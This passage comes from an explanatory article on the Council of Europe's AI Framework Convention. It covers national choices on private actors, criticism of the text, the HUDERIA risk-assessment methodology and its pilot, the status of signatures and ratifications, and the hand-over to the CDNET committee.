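Norway declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Its rules for the company would therefore have to provide for transparency, accountability, equal treatment, risk assessment and effective remedies. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection might already do much of this, and the treaty allows states to rely on them. The woman would bring her complaint under Norwegian law, because the treaty places duties on Norway, not the company.

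Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name any. It would still have to address the risk of unfair hiring, but it could do so with official guidance or an industry code. The treaty would not require it to give the woman the specific remedies and safeguards in Chapter IV, though its other human rights obligations would continue to apply. Ukrainian law might protect her just as well as Norwegian law, but Ukraine has promised the other parties less than Norway has.

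The EU will apply Chapters II to VI to companies through its AI Act and, according to its declaration, other EU laws may contribute. The AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so once the relevant rules apply, their providers must manage the risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. The EU thus made the fuller commitment without promising new legislation.

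For now the example is hypothetical, because the treaty is not yet in force and neither Norway nor Ukraine has ratified it.

### Criticism of the text and the case for flexibility

The criticism began before the final plenary had ended. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) told delegates it was concerned about the content of the draft and how the committee had examined it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy joined the statement, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, joined part of it.

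Global Partners Digital objected that "other appropriate measures" could mean only non-binding codes or self-regulation. It also criticised the security exemption and feared that protection would vary widely between countries. In its statement on the final plenary, the European Data Protection Supervisor regretted the lack of "red lines", meaning bans on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks. Schneider's first draft had contained such bans, but the final treaty only requires states to assess whether they need a ban or moratorium.

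*Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* records that the Parliamentary Assembly adopted its opinion on the draft by 66 votes to none on 18 April 2024. The Assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors" (quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*). According to Digital Watch, it also called on states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratify it. States can do so without any change to the text, since Article 3(1)(b) already gives them that option.

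Defenders of the text argue that a treaty for countries with very different legal systems needs flexibility. The explanatory report gives this reason for letting each party decide how to carry out its duties. During the talks, CADE gave a political reason, that the treaty would have less power and reach without the signatures of the United States, Canada and Japan. Despite its objections, Global Partners Digital thought the outcome "undoubtedly better" than excluding companies completely.

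The signatures give this defence some support. All five countries that Akin listed as opponents of binding rules for companies have signed the treaty, but by October 2026 none had ratified it or declared how it would deal with companies. The negotiators compromised to accommodate governments that might otherwise have stayed out, but any party can choose the weaker option, including European states. Ukraine, a Council of Europe member state, has already done so.

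### The American signature since 2024

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden. Overheid.nl still listed that signature in October 2026, with no ratification and no declaration. Article 3(1)(b) lets a state wait until it ratifies to make its declaration, so the missing declaration is not a breach.

Soon after the signing, Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which the industry groups had called "historic" in their letter to Blinken. The revocation did not cancel the US signature, but unless the United States ratifies the treaty, it has no obligation under it to address the risks from its companies' AI, even by voluntary measures.

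## Mario Hernández Ramos: risk assessment, ratification and the successor committee

When Mario Hernández Ramos became chair in September 2024, the treaty had been negotiated but was not yet binding. He had until the end of the year to complete HUDERIA, the committee's method for assessing the risks of AI systems. He also spent much of his term promoting the treaty, which no state had ratified.

### A constitutional lawyer in the chair

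Hernández Ramos, the constitutional law professor who had led Spain's delegation from the start, often promoted the treaty at universities while he was chair. On 5 September 2025, a year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, members of the Bureau and academics met in Madrid to discuss the rule of law, democracy and risk assessment. The Council of Europe's report on the November 2025 plenary also mentions events at universities in Trieste, Pavia, Athens and Leuven.

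Hernández Ramos set out his views in a signed message on the Council of Europe's web page about the CAI, written in late 2024 while HUDERIA was still a draft. He wrote that the treaty should set a standard "in all societies where human beings are at their core". He therefore valued its openness to countries outside the Council of Europe, including those that had not helped to negotiate it. The treaty's final clauses are more restrictive than his message suggests. A non-member state that did not help draft the treaty can join only after it enters into force, and only if the Committee of Ministers invites that state.

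He also liked the treaty's focus on the severity and likelihood of an AI system's potential harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments need a method to judge these, and he presented HUDERIA as that method. He acknowledged that other ways of assessing human rights risks already existed, but he thought HUDERIA improved on them by considering a system's technical features together with the setting in which people develop and use it. It also drew on all of the Council of Europe's law, especially its law on democracy and the rule of law.

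That last point matters because some harms do not fall on an identifiable person. If judges rely on risk scores that they cannot explain, people may lose confidence in the courts even when each ruling is correct. An assessment that considered only each defendant's rights could miss this harm.

### Why HUDERIA is separate from the treaty

HUDERIA grew out of a recommendation by CAHAI, the CAI's predecessor. The secretariat developed it with David Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. They presented a draft in January 2023, at the same plenary that confirmed the closed Drafting Group.

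Schneider, then still chair, proposed negotiating the method separately because both texts were complex and important. He wanted to finish the treaty first and then the method, after consulting outside groups. The Council of Europe's report of the meeting sets out his plan for three levels of rules and guidance:

1. The treaty would contain a general duty to assess risks and impacts, with certain required steps. This became Article 16.
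2. A non-binding document, now the HUDERIA Methodology, would guide states in carrying out that duty.
3. A practical model, also non-binding, would help people apply the methodology to actual systems.

The committee agreed that the methodology should be a separate, non-binding document that supported the treaty, but did not yet decide who should adopt it. Schneider had offered two options. The Committee of Ministers could issue it as a recommendation, which would carry political weight but only for the 46 member states, and the ministers would have to approve every revision. If the CAI adopted it instead, it would have less authority but be easier to update, although all the voting members would still have to agree.

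In September 2024 the committee chose to adopt the methodology itself and have the ministers take note of it. Hernández Ramos completed a project whose basic design Schneider had proposed 20 months earlier.

### How an assessment works

Suppose a city wants to use an AI system to choose which housing benefit claims its staff should check for fraud. In the version that Leslie and the secretariat presented in January 2023, HUDERIA had five parts:

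1. In the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), the city's team examines what the system is for, how it works and where staff will use it. The team then identifies the rights and institutions it could affect. A false alarm might delay a tenant's rent money, for example, and past fraud investigations might have concentrated on certain neighbourhoods.
2. The stakeholder engagement process brings in people with an interest in the outcome, such as tenants, caseworkers and advice charities. They may know of problems that the developers have missed.
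3. In the risk and impact assessment, the team judges how serious each possible harm would be and how likely it is. A delayed payment that leads to an eviction is more serious than an unnecessary phone call.
4. The mitigation plan sets out how the city will prevent or reduce those harms. It might require a caseworker to review every alert before anyone stops a payment, and give tenants a quick way to appeal.
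5. The team repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change, from the first design until the city stops using it.

Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe’s Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology* (2024) lists four main elements of the methodology, not including the repeated review. It also notes that the methodology is for both public and private bodies.

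The drafters tried to make HUDERIA "algorithm neutral", so that it would work for many kinds of AI and not become outdated as the technology changed. They also left national authorities a "margin of appreciation", a term from European human rights law for the freedom to make choices that suit a country's circumstances.

### The pilot and the criticisms of September 2024

Seven countries tried the draft in June and July 2024: Andorra, Moldova, the Netherlands, Ukraine, Canada, Israel and Japan. Each sent a team from several disciplines. Five brought systems they already used or were developing, and the Alan Turing Institute supplied an invented case for the other two. The teams attended a one-hour introduction, four three-hour online workshops and a final feedback session.

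The organisers wanted to know whether the method was useful in practice and compatible with the standards industry already used. They used the teams' comments to improve the draft, according to the Council of Europe's report of the September 2024 plenary. A trial of this length could show whether officials understood the method, but not whether it prevented harm. It was also not an independent evaluation, since the institute that helped write HUDERIA presented the results to the committee.

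Delegations at the September plenary supported the project but wanted extensive changes to the draft. They found it hard to use and asked for a core text of no more than 20 to 25 pages, with specialist material in appendices. They also wanted a clear explanation in the introduction of how the method related to the treaty, and more guidance on who in an AI team should do what.

They found COBRA's technical terms inconsistent and wanted a better explanation of how it set levels of risk. They also asked for clearer guidance on identifying effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and said this guidance should reflect the method's "global character". Hernández Ramos considered this part HUDERIA's particular strength. He described it as containing all of the Council of Europe's law, which is hard to reconcile with the wish for a global method, because Canada and Japan are not subject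 to the European Court of Human Rights.

Delegations also wanted teams to consider whether to go ahead with a project at all, which they called the "zero" question. In the housing benefit example, adding safeguards might not be enough, and the city might have to abandon the system. Other requests were to bring the section on remedies into line with the treaty and to describe events that should trigger a new assessment.

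The secretariat revised the draft and sent it to delegations for written comments. The CAI adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, ten weeks after the September plenary and about a month before its deadline.

### From the methodology to the HUDERIA Model

The committee then worked on the practical model and on training. In June 2025 about 90 people attended the first HUDERIA Academy, a three-day course in Strasbourg. They came from justice ministries, data protection authorities, parliaments, ombudsperson institutions and security services, although the treaty exempts national security. At a workshop in Bucharest in September, participants applied the method to a cybercrime case.

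Ukraine tested HUDERIA in its "sandbox" for AI and blockchain startups, a programme in which companies develop products with guidance from public authorities. When Italy's delegation asked what governments gained from this, Ukraine replied that officials learned what difficulties companies faced and could use that knowledge to make policy.

At its last plenary, in November 2025, the CAI adopted the first part of the HUDERIA Model, a set of resources for carrying out the COBRA analysis. Hernández Ramos had presented the results of a working group that met in September. Delegations discussed the wording of questions, the terminology and the references to rights. They wanted work on the model to continue, but recalled its "non-binding and inspirational character". The experts proposed an online tool to make the resources easier to use. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical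 Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes later discussions of that tool, of ways for people to raise complaints and of the needs of private companies.

### What a non-binding method can and cannot do

HUDERIA gives governments and companies a procedure that they would otherwise have to design themselves. They can adopt all or part of it, or combine it with their existing checks. Countries outside the treaty can use it too. At a meeting in April 2026, representatives of South Korea and Egypt said that national approaches should align with international models such as HUDERIA.

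HUDERIA cannot oblige anyone to carry out an assessment. Once the treaty is in force, Article 16 will require the states that have ratified it to do so, but they may use another method. The secretariat and the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that HUDERIA was not even meant as an "interpretative aid" for the treaty. Following HUDERIA therefore does not guarantee that a state meets its treaty obligations, and carrying out less thorough assessments than HUDERIA recommends does not by itself breach them.

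In the housing benefit example, tenants could not take the city to court merely because it had skipped HUDERIA's consultation stage. They would need to rely on national law or another human rights obligation. A government could change this by passing a law that requires its agencies to follow HUDERIA, or by writing the method into its contracts with suppliers.

There is more evidence of interest in HUDERIA than of results. Several organisations told the CAI's successor committee in April 2026 that they used the method or drew ideas from it, but the Council of Europe's report of that meeting does not describe any system they changed or abandoned as a result. In November 2025 the Council of Europe's internal oversight directorate announced that it would evaluate the organisation's work on AI, including how effective that work had been.

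### Signatures and ratifications

The Council of Europe convention was not yet in force in October 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026.

| Signatories in October 2026 | Number | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | 0 |
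| Other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |

Eight of these signatures came while Hernández Ramos chaired the CAI, from Montenegro's in November 2024 to Bosnia and Herzegovina's in December 2025. Three more followed in 2026, the latest from Albania on 15 June. The meeting reports do not show how much his promotional work influenced these decisions.

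According to a Council of Europe leaflet, the signatories include "all G7 members". Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States signed individually, while France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU. No EU country has signed separately. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not signed.

Mobile World Live reported in *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts as one of the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The treaty therefore needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Unless EU countries decide to join separately, those three must come from the 15 member states in the table or from the four that have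 not signed.

In April 2026 Moldova, Canada and Israel reported that they were trying to speed up ratification. If all three succeeded, the treaty would have four ratifications, but only Moldova's would count towards the three required from member states. Two more member states would have to ratify, bringing the total to six. Ratifications by Moldova, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom would be enough without any from outside Europe.

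Supporters continued to promote the treaty after the CAI's mandate ended. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes an anniversary conference in Zurich on 7 September 2026 that was part of the preparations for an AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

### The move to CDNET

On 18 November 2025 the Committee of Ministers decided to replace the CAI with the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), whose mandate runs from January 2026 to the end of 2027. CDNET did not meet until April 2026, so the former CAI Bureau and the secretariat prepared its papers. They also encouraged countries to sign and ratify the treaty. Hernández Ramos, as former chair, reported on the transition at CDNET's first plenary.

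At that meeting the members elected Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026). Both men had held the same posts in the CAI since September 2024. The committee also made Hernández Ramos its rapporteur on gender equality and chose Schneider to represent it in the Council of Europe's committee on media and the information society, which he had once chaired.

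The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) make CDNET the "custodian" of the treaty until it enters into force and its parties can set up their own conference. In that role, CDNET monitors and promotes signatures and ratifications. It must also continue the work on HUDERIA, study trends in AI use and propose common policies, which may include new standards. By the end of 2027, it must write a report on the Council of Europe's long-term approach to emerging technologies.

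Five further pieces of the HUDERIA Model are on its list:

| Component | Deadline | Next step after the April 2026 plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk analysis and stakeholder engagement | End of 2026 | Members to examine a revised text on engagement in writing |
| 2. Roles and responsibilities in AI projects | End of 2026 | Chair and secretariat to prepare a draft for the October plenary |
| 3. Guidelines for buying AI systems | End of 2027 | Online working group |
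| 4. Compatibility with other rules and standards | End of 2027 | Online working group |
| 5. Templates and workflow | End of 2027 | Discussion postponed |

None of the components deals specifically with impact assessment or mitigation, which are the third and fourth parts of a HUDERIA assessment, though the templates may cover them. Members wanted the model to be practical for small and medium-sized companies. They also asked for more attention to people an AI system affects indirectly.

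### Whether to go beyond AI

CDNET's name covers more than AI, and in April its members discussed whether its work should too. They mentioned quantum technologies, neurotechnology (devices that interact with the brain and nervous system), robotics and online hate speech. They were also interested in AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company. The committee has to decide this itself and did not do so at its first meeting.

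The committee's terms of reference allow it to cover technologies other than AI, but eight of the 11 tasks with deadlines concern AI alone, and seven of those are about HUDERIA. The committee normally has only two plenaries a year, so it would have little time for other technologies before 2028 unless it dropped some of this work. The study of AI trends is due in June 2027, six months before the report on long-term strategy, and could help members decide which other technologies deserve attention.

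### The Turkish objection

In April CDNET admitted 34 civil society, professional and other organisations as observers. They included Homo Digitalis and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had both protested against their exclusion from the CAI's Drafting Group. Türkiye objected to one other applicant, the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), an Amsterdam-based group of 36 organisations in 26 countries. The meeting report gives no reason for the objection.

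On 16 April the committee unanimously accepted the objection and closed the matter. The next day the Netherlands asked it to reconsider, and the committee reopened the case but could not agree on what to do. In a letter to members, the CDNET Secretariat (2026) explained that two-thirds of them, or 31 of the 46 member states, could refer the application to the Committee of Ministers, and asked them to vote in writing by 8 June. CDNET's final report of the meeting, dated the same day, still lists INACH's application as pending.

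Unlike the CAI, CDNET can decide matters of substance by a vote. But a single government can still keep an organisation out unless enough others are willing to take the dispute to the ministers.

### The October plenary

CDNET scheduled its second plenary for 21–23 October 2026, when it was due to adopt a proposal for Component 2, on who is responsible for each part of an AI project. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists the October meeting but no decisions from it, and dates the next plenary 6–8 April 2027. If members did not adopt the component in October, they would have to do so in writing to meet the 31 December deadline.
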